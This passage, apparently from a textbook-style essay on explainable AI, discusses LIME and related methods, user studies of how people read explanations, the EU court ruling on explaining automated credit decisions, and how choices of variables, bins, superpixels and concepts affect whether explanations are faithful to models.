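The study used 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate machine-learning course, because the task required some understanding of misleading correlations. The students saw ten predictions, including mistakes in classifying a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the students the same photographs with explanations highlighting the parts of each image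 that contributed to the prediction, and repeated the questions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three evaluators independently read each student's answers and decided by majority whether the student had mentioned snow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. Even so, at least 13 of the 27 students mentioned snow only after seeing the explanations, which is a large change.

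The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. The students answered the same questions about the same ten photographs twice, and some might have noticed the snow on the second look or become more suspicious just because they were asked again. A group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how often this happens. The students also never judged a good classifier. They were right to trust this one less, but we can't tell from the experiment whether explanations helped them recognise a bad model or would have made them distrust any model.

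None of the three experiments gave two audiences the same explanations and the same task, so they don't test whether interpretability depends on the audience.

### How expertise changes what people read into an explanation

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed the same explanations to 96 students on a university AI course and 83 crowd workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups did not differ significantly in age or level of education.

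Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots trying to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they explained themselves:

- One gave reasons in ordinary language, for example that it had to wait for a break between the boulders.
- One just stated its action, such as standing still.
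- One displayed the numbers that determined its choice, which were estimates of how useful each possible action would be. Nothing on the screen said what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to.

Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence, how understandable their explanations were and how much confidence they inspired. Both groups found the numbers the least understandable. Yet the AI students ranked the robot that displayed numbers as more intelligent than the one that stated its actions, while the crowd workers ranked no robot as significantly more intelligent than another. The crowd workers, but not the students, had more confidence in the robot that stated its actions than in the one that displayed numbers.

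According to Ehsan and colleagues, both groups trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. Lahaye (2024) quotes some of the participants in the lecture slides *Explainable AI*. One student did not understand the robot's method but could see that it was using calculations to decide where to move. A participant without an AI background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand its output.

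All three robots took the same actions, so none deserved to rank higher for ability. Participants had to rank them without ties, but that can't explain why their preferences were so consistent. The study measured impressions rather than performance, and its AI group consisted of undergraduates. It therefore shows that training can change how people react to numbers, but not that experienced engineers make worse decisions.

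In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave working data scientists problems with known answers. The researchers introduced several faults into US census data from 1994, then trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so that the model's predictions jumped at that age.

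Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each used one of two tools to explore the data and a model. One was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and a user can plot each contribution as a curve. The other was SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

Only four of the eleven participants noticed the problem with age, and on average they identified 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

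The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score represented on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. About half of the participants saw charts that the researchers had sabotaged by rearranging the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they considered it no less ready for deployment than the other participants did.

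More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the link between experience and scepticism was weak. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model. One participant with two months' experience worried about the jump around age 38, while another with four years' experience saw "no red flags" in a sabotaged version.

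The wolf-or-husky students did much better than the data scientists, although they were probably less experienced. This may be because they had something easier to interpret. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch of a photograph shows snow, and can easily realise that snow is not part of a wolf. To spot the problem with age, the data scientists had to understand a score on an unfamiliar chart and then ask why one year of age should matter so much.

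*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared machine-learning practitioners with and without access to interpretability tools, a comparison that Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier work lacked. In this preregistered experiment with 119 participants, those with the tools spent a fifth of the time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

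This undermines the assumption that practitioners will use an explanation as a starting point for investigation, though it doesn't overturn the 2016 results, which involved different tools and much more obvious faults. A chart can lead practitioners to stop investigating, and technical training seems to only partly prevent this.

### What a refused customer must be told

The person affected by a decision often has the least technical knowledge and the most at stake. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what such a person can demand to know.

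A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient. The information also appeared to be wrong, because it suggested CK's credit standing was very good.

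A second court, in Vienna, had to decide exactly what the company should disclose, and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert asked for the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that CK could check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

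The Court started by comparing translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has a certain value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so CK would need to be able to both understand the information and use it.

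It then said that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The company must instead describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. It must do so even when the process is complex.

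With the formula and all her values, CK might have been able to recalculate her score, but she could still have been unsure which facts about her had made the difference or whether she had grounds to object. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. For example, the company could say that the operator would have received a positive assessment if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. CK could then check that the company had the right dates, or argue that moving house is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month.

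The judgment leaves the Vienna court to decide whether this type of explanation is enough in CK's case. It also doesn't forbid companies from giving a formula, as long as they explain the decision in a form the person can understand.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. One decision can therefore require two explanations, a concise one for CK and a detailed one for the authority or court that weighs her rights against the company's. They may differ greatly in form, but both must describe the same assessment.

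### Telling people what they like

If an explanation only had to be interpretable to its audience, a company could tell people whatever they find easiest to accept. A lender might blame a refusal on income, which most applicants would consider a normal reason, even if the postcode mattered more.

This objection to interpretability on its own is correct. A soothing falsehood may work very well if the task is to make an applicant stop complaining, and audience reactions offer little protection against it. In Ehsan and colleagues' study, the AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons in ordinary language first on all five qualities. But those reasons came from a separate language system trained to produce plausible accounts of the robot's behaviour, as if a person were thinking aloud, so the robot's popularity is not evidence that its reasons were the real ones. Ehsan and colleagues warn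 that companies could use explanations to manipulate trust.

The requirement of local faithfulness answers the objection, because the audience may determine an explanation's form and level of detail but not whether its content is true. In LIME's objective, a designer can adapt the variables, the type of surrogate and the maximum length to the reader. But L, the measure of unfaithfulness, compares the surrogate's predictions only with the model's and has no term for whether the reader likes the result.

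A lender could mislead an applicant even with true facts, by choosing which ones to mention. Suppose her income lowered her predicted probability of repayment by 0.02 and her postcode lowered it by 0.30. "Your income counted against you" is true, but it would lead her to expect that a higher income would make a real difference. If the explanation has room for only one reason, it should give the postcode. LIME would normally select the postcode too, because leaving out the variable with the larger effect produces larger errors when that variable changes. The lender can limit the number of reasons to suit the audience, but should not choose a reason merely because it is more welcome.

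The company providing an explanation and the person reading it may want it for different purposes. Dun & Bradstreet may have wanted to end a dispute while revealing as little as possible, whereas CK wanted to challenge its assessment of her. The Court relied on the law to decide which purpose the explanation had to serve. It also required the company to explain the difference between the favourable result it had reported to CK and the unfavourable one the operator had received. The favourable version was easier to understand, but it did not describe the assessment that had led to the refusal, so it could not help CK contest that decision.

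## Explaining in variables other than the model's features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on several models, including a random forest that classified reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. A program called word2vec turned each word of a review into an embedding, and the forest received only the average of these embeddings. Its features were the coordinates of that average, so a list of the influential ones would mean nothing to a reader.

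Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the variables in an explanation may need to differ from the model's features. A developer could avoid this need by using only models with readable features, but LIME has to work for any model. LIME explains the forest's predictions using the words in the review, even though none of the forest's features represents a word.

Choosing the new variables is difficult because the choice limits which facts about the model an explanation can express. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that this choice defines the question the explanation answers.

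### From the new variables back to the model

Ribeiro and colleagues represent the instance in two ways. The first, x ∈ ℝᵈ, is the list of d numbers that the model computes with. The second, x′ ∈ {0,1}ᵈ′, is a list of d′ ones and zeros, each recording whether a part of the instance that people can recognise is present. They call x′ the interpretable representation.

LIME makes altered copies by changing some of the ones in x′ to zeros. The model can't take ones and zeros as input, so LIME has to convert each copy z′ back into a list of d numbers, z. If rₓ stands for this conversion, then z = rₓ(z′). LIME fits the surrogate g so that, for copies close to the instance,

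g(z′) ≈ f(rₓ(z′))

The surrogate therefore approximates the model only on inputs that rₓ can produce. An attribution measures the effect of the change rₓ makes to the input when a one becomes a zero.

For the sentence "The plot is not good", x′ is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and there are 2⁵ = 32 possible copies, including the original. The copy (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) becomes "The plot is good", and the forest receives the average of the word2vec embeddings of those four words. If the predicted probability of a positive review rises sharply, "not" gets a large negative weight.

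Sokol and Flach point out that text has an advantage here, because text classifiers accept inputs of any length and LIME can actually remove a word. But a list of separate words ignores their order and combinations. A linear surrogate has to give "good" one fixed weight, although the word's effect on the forest may depend on whether "not" comes before it. Sokol and Flach suggest using groups of words as variables, so "not good" could be a single variable.

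A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so a list of the important ones would be useless as an explanation. LIME first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. If there are 40 patches, x′ is a vector of 40 ones. When entries are changed to zero, rₓ covers up the corresponding patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained Inception's predictions for a photograph by showing which patches of the image supported each label. Inception gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, but the patches supporting "electric guitar" included the fretboard, so a person can see that the mistake was reasonable.

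For tables of numbers, LIME needs the extra step of dividing each feature's values into bins. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two numerical features, which could be an applicant's years at her current address and her bank balance in thousands of euros. Suppose LIME divides the years into three bins (under 2, 2 to 7, and over 7) and the balance into two (below zero, and zero or more). An applicant with 4 years and a balance of 2 falls into the middle bin for years and the upper bin for balance. LIME keeps only those two bins as variables, so x′ is (1, 1). The weight on the first variable then shows whether being between 2 and 7 years, rather than outside that range, counted for or against her.

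Converting back is harder for a table than for a sentence. The copy (0, 1) shows only that the years are outside the range from 2 to 7, so they could be 1 or 30. LIME chooses a bin at random and then draws a number from it. Two copies with identical ones and zeros can therefore produce different predictions, and running LIME twice can produce different explanations.

| Input | What the model computes with | What each variable in x′ records | What LIME does when the variable is 0 |
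|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Coordinates of embeddings | Whether a word is present | Deletes the word |
| Photograph | Colour values of pixels | Whether a superpixel is visible | Covers the superpixel with a plain colour |
| Table | Numbers, often rescaled | Whether a value is in the same bin as the instance's value | Draws a random value from another bin |

Sokol and colleagues suggest avoiding the random step for tables by altering the original numbers first and then sorting them into bins. Each altered copy then has both numbers and bins from the start, so it doesn't need to be converted back. This doesn't work for photographs, because randomly altering individual pixels doesn't produce a meaningful variation.

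### Readable columns that still confuse people

Sokol and Flach remark that tables often don't need a separate representation, since people can understand the columns. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues found this too optimistic when they worked with experts in five fields (*The Need for Interpretable Features*, 2022).

In one project, they explained a model's predictions to child-welfare screeners, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. The model was a linear regression that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the screeners saw how much individual features contributed to the score. The model had over 400 features, all chosen by people and described in ordinary English, but most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

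One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". This wording comes from one-hot encoding, which replaces a column of categories with a true-or-false column for each category, because many models only accept numbers. The screeners preferred ordinary statements such as "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings" followed by "FALSE".

Developers often make such changes so that a model can use the data, and Zytek and colleagues propose undoing them for the explanation. They observe that common software libraries have functions for one-hot encoding but none for reversing it. They also suggest returning rescaled numbers to their original units, marking values that a program filled in for missing ones, and using bins with a real-world meaning, such as "infant" and "teenager".

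Some of these changes lose nothing. Suppose a linear model uses (age − 40)/12 instead of age and gives it a weight of 0.6. A 34-year-old has a value of −0.5, which means little to most readers, but the explanation can give the age as 34 and the weight as 0.05 per year, which describes the same calculation. An explainer can also add up a linear model's contributions from all the true-or-false columns for occupation and report one contribution for occupation.

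Other changes do lose information. Zytek and colleagues suggest combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into a total. If the model adds three points for each physical-abuse referral but only one for each emotional-abuse referral, no single weight is correct for "one more referral". An explanation could still report how much all the referrals contributed together, but a screener couldn't use that figure to predict the effect of another one.

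Explaining a prediction in the dataset's original columns, rather than one-hot encoded ones, is easier for the reader and avoids giving the model some impossible inputs. In the US census data used in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), one-hot encoding turns 12 readable columns into 106. An explanation that used the encoded columns would give occupation alone 15 attributions. LIME would also alter those columns independently, and so query the model on people with two occupations or none.

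Another feature troubled a child-welfare expert, and rewording it could not have fixed the problem. The risk score fell significantly when two parents had missing dates of birth, "which I can't imagine is protective", the expert said. The expert understood the feature but couldn't see why it should reduce the risk. A faithful explanation still had to include it, as with "Posting" in the newsgroup example. Zytek and colleagues say developers can avoid such features only by selecting different ones for the model.

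Security analysts used a model to detect malware that generates large numbers of internet domain names and tries to contact each one until it reaches the attacker. The model's features summarised a computer's activity, for example by counting its failed requests. The analysts found the relevant sections of the raw logs more useful than better names for these features, because they had to investigate the specific domains the computer had tried to contact.

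The logs help an analyst decide whether there is an attack, but they don't show how the model reached its prediction. An explanation for someone checking the model would also have to identify the features that mattered and the log entries that produced them. Zytek and colleagues call a feature "trackable" if a user can connect it to its original data. They found the same need among six clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery, for whom the recorded signal was more useful than an average pulse.

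These are reports from the researchers' own projects, not experiments comparing two versions of an explanation. Little better evidence was available. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, and only 30 gave even a brief definition or a way to measure them. Just one directly measured with users how interpretable the features were.

### Effects the variables cannot express

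Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some representations can't explain certain behaviour. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-tinted photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain this prediction, because the tint covers the whole photograph.

Covering one patch removes the tint from that patch only. If the model responds to the total amount of sepia, each patch gets a small positive weight, roughly in proportion to its size. The surrogate could then predict the model's output for partly covered photographs very accurately. But a reader who sees the ten largest patches highlighted might conclude that the model had recognised an old car. The surrogate's accuracy would not reveal this mistake, because LIME compares the surrogate with the model only on copies that rₓ can produce, and none of them shows the same scene in different colours.

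An explainer could add a variable for colour, where 1 keeps the original colours and 0 removes the tint. The surrogate could then give most of the weight to that variable. Adding the variable is easy once someone suspects that colour matters, but LIME cannot propose it, so the person who chooses the variables has to anticipate the kinds of things the model might use.

### What replaces a missing part

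To remove a superpixel (a patch of a photograph), LIME has to cover it with something, so an attribution always depends on what LIME puts there. According to Sokol and Flach, LIME uses the patch's own average colour. They tried this on a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they covered every patch except one, the probability was still 77% if they used each patch's average colour, but fell to 9% if they used black.

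The fill colour has a large effect on the explanation, even when the photograph, model and patches stay the same. A linear surrogate predicts that covering several patches will lower the probability by the sum of their weights. To match the model on these two copies, the surrogate would need weights for the covered patches that add up to 0.06 with average colours and 0.74 with black.

Sokol and Flach explain that patches of average colour can look like a blurred version of the original image. A patch of plain background hardly changes. Where patch boundaries follow the outlines of objects, those outlines remain visible and may be enough for the classifier to recognise the dog.

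They then tested the effect on 100 photographs, dividing each into 5 to 40 patches and covering an increasing number of them. They compared average colours with six fixed colours, including black, white and pink, and with a random colour for each patch. Average colours changed the classifier's predictions least. The gap grew as the patches became smaller, since a small patch is more likely to be nearly uniform in colour already. They conclude that explainers should avoid average colours.

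This is good evidence that average colours leave information behind, but it doesn't show that black removes a patch without other effects. Ordinary photographs don't contain large black polygons, so part of the fall from 83% to 9% could be due to the picture being unfamiliar. The fixed colours all gave similar results, so the effect doesn't seem specific to black, but they all make the photograph look strange.

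A more natural method would be to fill the gap with what was probably behind the object. Sokol and Flach consider this the most meaningful option but difficult to automate, and it only works well if each patch contains a complete object. Even then, the attribution would measure only how the prediction changes when, say, grass replaces the dog's head. An explanation that gives the head's contribution as 0.3 is therefore incomplete unless it also states what replaced the head.

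### What bins hide

Binning hides the point at which a model's prediction changes. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants with less than 5 years at their address and accepts everyone else. An applicant with 4 years falls in the bin from 2 to 7, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. She can't learn from the explanation that one more year would have been enough, although the Court of Justice suggested that such information might satisfy a customer's right to an explanation.

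Merging the other bins also makes the weight depend on where the altered copies happen to fall. Suppose the model's average predicted probability of repayment is 0.30 for people with under 2 years at their address, 0.60 for 2 to 7 years and 0.90 for over 7 years. LIME's variable records only whether the value is in the middle bin, so it treats 1 year and 30 years as the same. The table shows how this affects the weight, assuming that nothing else affects the prediction. All the numbers are invented.

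| Copies outside the middle bin | Average prediction outside the bin | Weight of "2 to 7 years" |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters under 2 years, one quarter over 7 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Half under 2 years, half over 7 | 0.60 | 0 |
| One quarter under 2 years, three quarters over 7 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

In the second row, the explanation gives no weight to the only variable the model uses. In the other two rows, even the sign of the weight depends on the sampling. Sokol and Flach use the equations for fitting a linear surrogate to show that the weight depends on the number of copies in each bin. They warn that someone could exploit this to manipulate an explanation while using valid bins and samples.

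By default, LIME divides each numerical feature at its quartiles, so each bin contains a quarter of the data. The boundaries therefore depend on how the data are distributed, not on where the model's predictions change. LIME also uses the same bins for every instance. Sokol and Flach compare this to cutting one photograph into superpixels and then using the same outlines on unrelated photographs.

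They recommend choosing the bins with a decision tree, because a tree places its boundaries where the predictions change. In tests on four datasets, trees produced groups with more uniform outcomes than quartile binning did, using far fewer bins. On a dataset of Boston house prices, a tree with 80 groups did better than the 441 groups that the data occupied under quartile binning. However, the tests used actual outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so they don't measure how faithful the explanations would be to a particular model.

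Binning data before they reach the model can also change explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that grouping people's ages into ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in some importance rankings.

Patel looked at the same question with a fixed model, a random forest trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. He then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. With three equally wide bins, for example, everyone under 41.3 was given the age 29.2. He explained the predictions for 120 people under six ways of binning and compared the changes in the explanations with those from just rerunning the explanation method.

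SHAP's attributions for age changed by more than this random variation under all six ways of binning, while LIME's did so under only two. LIME's results varied more from run to run, which makes a real change harder to detect, so this difference doesn't show that LIME is better. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but 45% to 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP attribution with no change of class.

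The rankings, however, hardly changed. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because Patel's explanations had only 12 variables, so age could not have moved by 20 places. He also stresses that the model received different ages after binning, so the SHAP values partly reflected a real difference in the model's input. But both explanations call the variable "age", so someone who is 22 could receive an attribution for being 29.2 without knowing it.

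### Where to cut the picture

The choice of segmentation algorithm affects an explanation much as the choice of bins does. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They used LIME with several segmentation algorithms to explain 85 images that the network had correctly classified as infected. For each image, they compared the most important superpixel with an area that people had marked as relevant.

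Their measure was the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It equals 1 if the regions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. The average was 0.52 for Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm, and 0.89 after the researchers tuned Quickshift's settings. It reached 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed, two algorithms that give more control over the size and shape of the patches.

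These large differences don't show which explanation is the most faithful. The researchers tuned the algorithms to maximise overlap with the human markings, so an explanation scores well when it highlights what people expected to see. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the image, a faithful explanation would have scored close to zero. The study does show that a patch has to fit the parasite reasonably well before LIME can highlight it clearly.

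Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied a case where the network probably did rely on the wrong thing. They trained an image classifier on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories such as letters and invoices. Many of the documents carry identification codes that differ between categories. Earlier research had found that covering the codes substantially reduces the accuracy of classifiers trained on this collection.

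Telnoff and colleagues compared four ways of dividing a page into regions: Quickshift, SLIC, a plain grid, and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. They measured how well repeated runs of LIME agreed on the ranking of the regions by importance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They also measured R², the share of the variation in the classifier's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

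| Division of the page | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

The researchers credit the better results to regions that match the structure of a document. That can't be the whole reason, because the 4 × 4 grid had the highest agreement even though its regions don't depend on where the text is. It has only 16 regions, so LIME has far fewer weights to estimate. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the results much worse, which also suggests that the number of regions matters a lot.

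The identification codes are better evidence for using text boxes. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so anyone reading the SLIC explanation would almost certainly have missed it.

Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC's patches are so coarse that the code merges with the background. But a rank of 71 means SLIC cut that page into at least 71 patches, so in some documents it may instead have split the code between several patches, each with a small weight. Either problem would hide the code from the reader. A plain grid could also hide the code, however stable its explanations are, by putting it in a large cell with other text.

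### Concepts as variables

A highlighted patch shows where in an image the important feature is, but the reader has to work out what that feature is. If an explanation highlights the side of a zebra, the classifier may be responding to the stripes, the colour or the shape. Concept-based explanations use named variables such as "stripes" or, for a doctor looking at an image of a retina, "lesion" and "blood vessels".

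Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, review several ways of getting such variables. One influential method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), lets users define a concept by supplying examples. For "stripes", a user collects pictures with stripes and other pictures without them. The neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers h at an intermediate layer, and the method finds a direction v in which these numbers differ between the two groups. It then measures how the score for "zebra" responds to a small step in that direction:

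sensitivity = [F(h + εv) − F(h)] / ε

Here F is the part of the network that turns h into the score, and ε is a very small number. A positive sensitivity means that moving h towards "stripes" raises the score.

This is evidence that the network uses direction v, but the name "stripes" comes from the user's examples. If most of the striped animals in the pictures are standing on grass, v may partly represent grass. Mollapour and colleagues report that these explanations can change with the examples and the layer, even for the same model.

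Other methods find directions automatically and leave people to name them. Nobody has to collect labelled examples, and the explanation isn't limited to concepts someone thought of in advance. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested whether explanations from such methods match the models they describe.

They argue that a common test, deleting a concept and measuring how much the prediction changes, has the same weakness as covering a superpixel. Setting a concept's value to zero may not remove it completely and may affect other concepts. It can also give the rest of the network a combination of values unlike any it received in training, so the prediction may have little to do with the concept.

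Another common test uses the concept values to reconstruct the network's intermediate numbers, then runs the rest of the network on the result. The explanation passes if the prediction stays the same. However, meaningless concepts can pass too. If h contains 500 numbers, any 500 independent directions can reconstruct it perfectly, including directions chosen at random, so the network makes the same prediction even though the concepts explain nothing.

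Kumar and Ahuja therefore propose checking that a measure of faithfulness gives worse scores as more of the concepts become random. The earlier measures they examined failed this check. Their own measure uses only a linear calculation that combines how strongly each concept is present with its importance in the explanation. They chose this because it resembles how a reader has to get from the explanation to the prediction. By this measure, many methods that produce visually convincing concepts were not faithful.

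Changing a concept's value inside a network is a more direct way to test whether the network uses that concept. *Why Fake?* (2026) does this with a classifier that detects faked images. It takes pairs of images, breaks down the classifier's intermediate numbers for each image into concept values, and uses these values to create a synthetic version of the first image's numbers. It then checks whether the classifier's prediction changes to match its prediction for the second image. If the prediction changes this way, the classifier depends on the concept values, though people may still have given the concepts the wrong names.

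*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests concepts by keeping only the most important ones. On 5,790 photographs of birds, a model's accuracy was 76.46% both with all its concepts and with only the five that contributed most to each prediction. To check whether any five would do, the researchers also compared the top concepts with randomly chosen ones that contributed positively. The equal accuracy suggests that a short list of concepts can contain most of the information needed for a prediction, though it doesn't guarantee that each bird's prediction stayed the same.

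These models, called concept bottleneck models, first predict a set of concepts and then use them to make the final prediction. Mollapour and colleagues point to research showing that the concept values can carry hidden information about the answer, so this design does not guarantee that the concepts themselves matter. For example, a bird model might learn to output 0.71 for "blue wing" for one species and 0.74 for another. The next part of the model could use that difference to identify the species, while a reader would think the prediction was based on the colour of the wing.

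Mollapour and colleagues tested whether concept scores respond to the right parts of an image. They covered regions of retinal images and measured how the scores for concepts such as lesions and blood vessels changed. They compared scores from a medical image-segmentation model with scores from a model that combines images with language. The segmentation model's scores were more closely linked to the correct locations, but the other model did better on one test of faithfulness for blood vessels. Reliability therefore depended on both the concept and the method of detecting it, so a good result for lesions would not justify trusting the scores for other concepts.

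Even a perfect result on this test would show only that the "lesion" score depends on the lesions in the image. A separate diagnostic model might still base its diagnosis on something else. To find out, someone would have to change the lesion concept inside the diagnostic model and see whether the diagnosis changes.

*FaCT* (2025) instead builds concepts into the model's own calculation. Each class score is the sum of contributions from concepts, and each concept's value is a sum of contributions from pixels. There is no separate surrogate that could disagree with the model. The researchers report that their models remain competitive on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, although Kumar and Ahuja say that models designed to be interpretable often perform worse than black boxes.

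This settles whether the model uses its concepts, but people still have to work out what the concepts mean. If a concept responds to wheels and also to other round objects, calling it "wheel" will mislead readers even if the sum is exact. Such a model also has to replace the original one, so it can't explain the predictions of a black box already in use. For those predictions, someone still has to choose the concepts or find them automatically, and Kumar and Ahuja warn that any fixed list may omit something important that the model uses.

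## Why an explanation is rarely faithful everywhere

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing, the judge is likely to rely on it even if it is wrong about the model.

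A model that predicts pneumonia patients' risk of dying illustrates how faithfulness differs from several other virtues. Weld and Bansal's *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* describes the model, which Caruana and colleagues trained. It was very accurate on test data, but it predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma. The researchers concluded that the asthma patients in the data had typically received prompt, aggressive lung treatment.

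As with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, a faithful explanation has to list asthma as lowering the predicted risk, even though doctors would find this implausible and asthma itself doesn't lower the risk.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation, the correct answers to the model's task, or users' performance. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these explanations because they would trust the sensible-looking ones, yet the highlighted text would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

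This limits what the 2016 newsgroup experiments can show. Participants chose the better classifier with LIME's help, which is evidence that the explanations were useful but not that they were faithful. The word-removal experiment is better evidence of faithfulness, because deleting the words people had marked made the classifier more accurate on new pages, which would be surprising if it hadn't been using those words.

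### Matching outputs and matching steps

Suppose a lender has two programs that each receive an applicant's monthly income for the past twelve months. Program A adds up the twelve figures and approves the loan if the total is at least €24,000. Program B calculates the monthly average and approves the loan if it is at least €2,000. The programs give the same answer for every applicant. The explanation "your average monthly income was below €2,000" correctly predicts the refusals of both, but it describes only the steps of program B.

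An applicant has no reason to care about the difference, but an engineer might. If the lender starts collecting only six months of figures, program A will refuse anyone who earns less than €4,000 a month, while program B will work as before.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two programs are a counterexample. An explanation method that described them differently would fail a test based on this assumption, even if both descriptions were correct. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption in other people's work but leave its merits for later discussion.

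LIME has access only to a model's outputs, so it can't distinguish two programs that produce the same outputs through different steps. The local fidelity that Ribeiro and colleagues require likewise means matching the model's outputs, not its steps.

An explanation's match with a model's outputs can be weaker than it looks if it has been checked only on existing data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses models that predict whether a person will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate that predicts a person will be arrested "because they are black" could still reproduce many of the model's predictions.

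Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

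Changing the inputs can expose this kind of error. If an engineer changes only the recorded race in a copy of someone's file, a model that ignores race will give the same prediction, but the surrogate's prediction will change. An engineer can't tell programs A and B apart this way, whichever inputs they change.

### The argument against complete faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues state that it is "often impossible" for an explanation to be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. Combined with their view of readers' limits, the argument runs as follows:

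1. An explanation that is right about every input amounts to a complete description of the model.
2. A complete description of a complex model is more than its audience can grasp.
3. So no explanation of a complex model is both completely faithful and interpretable.

The phrase "complete description" is the weak point. An explanation that is right about every input completely describes the model's outputs, but not the steps that produce them, which can be far more complex.

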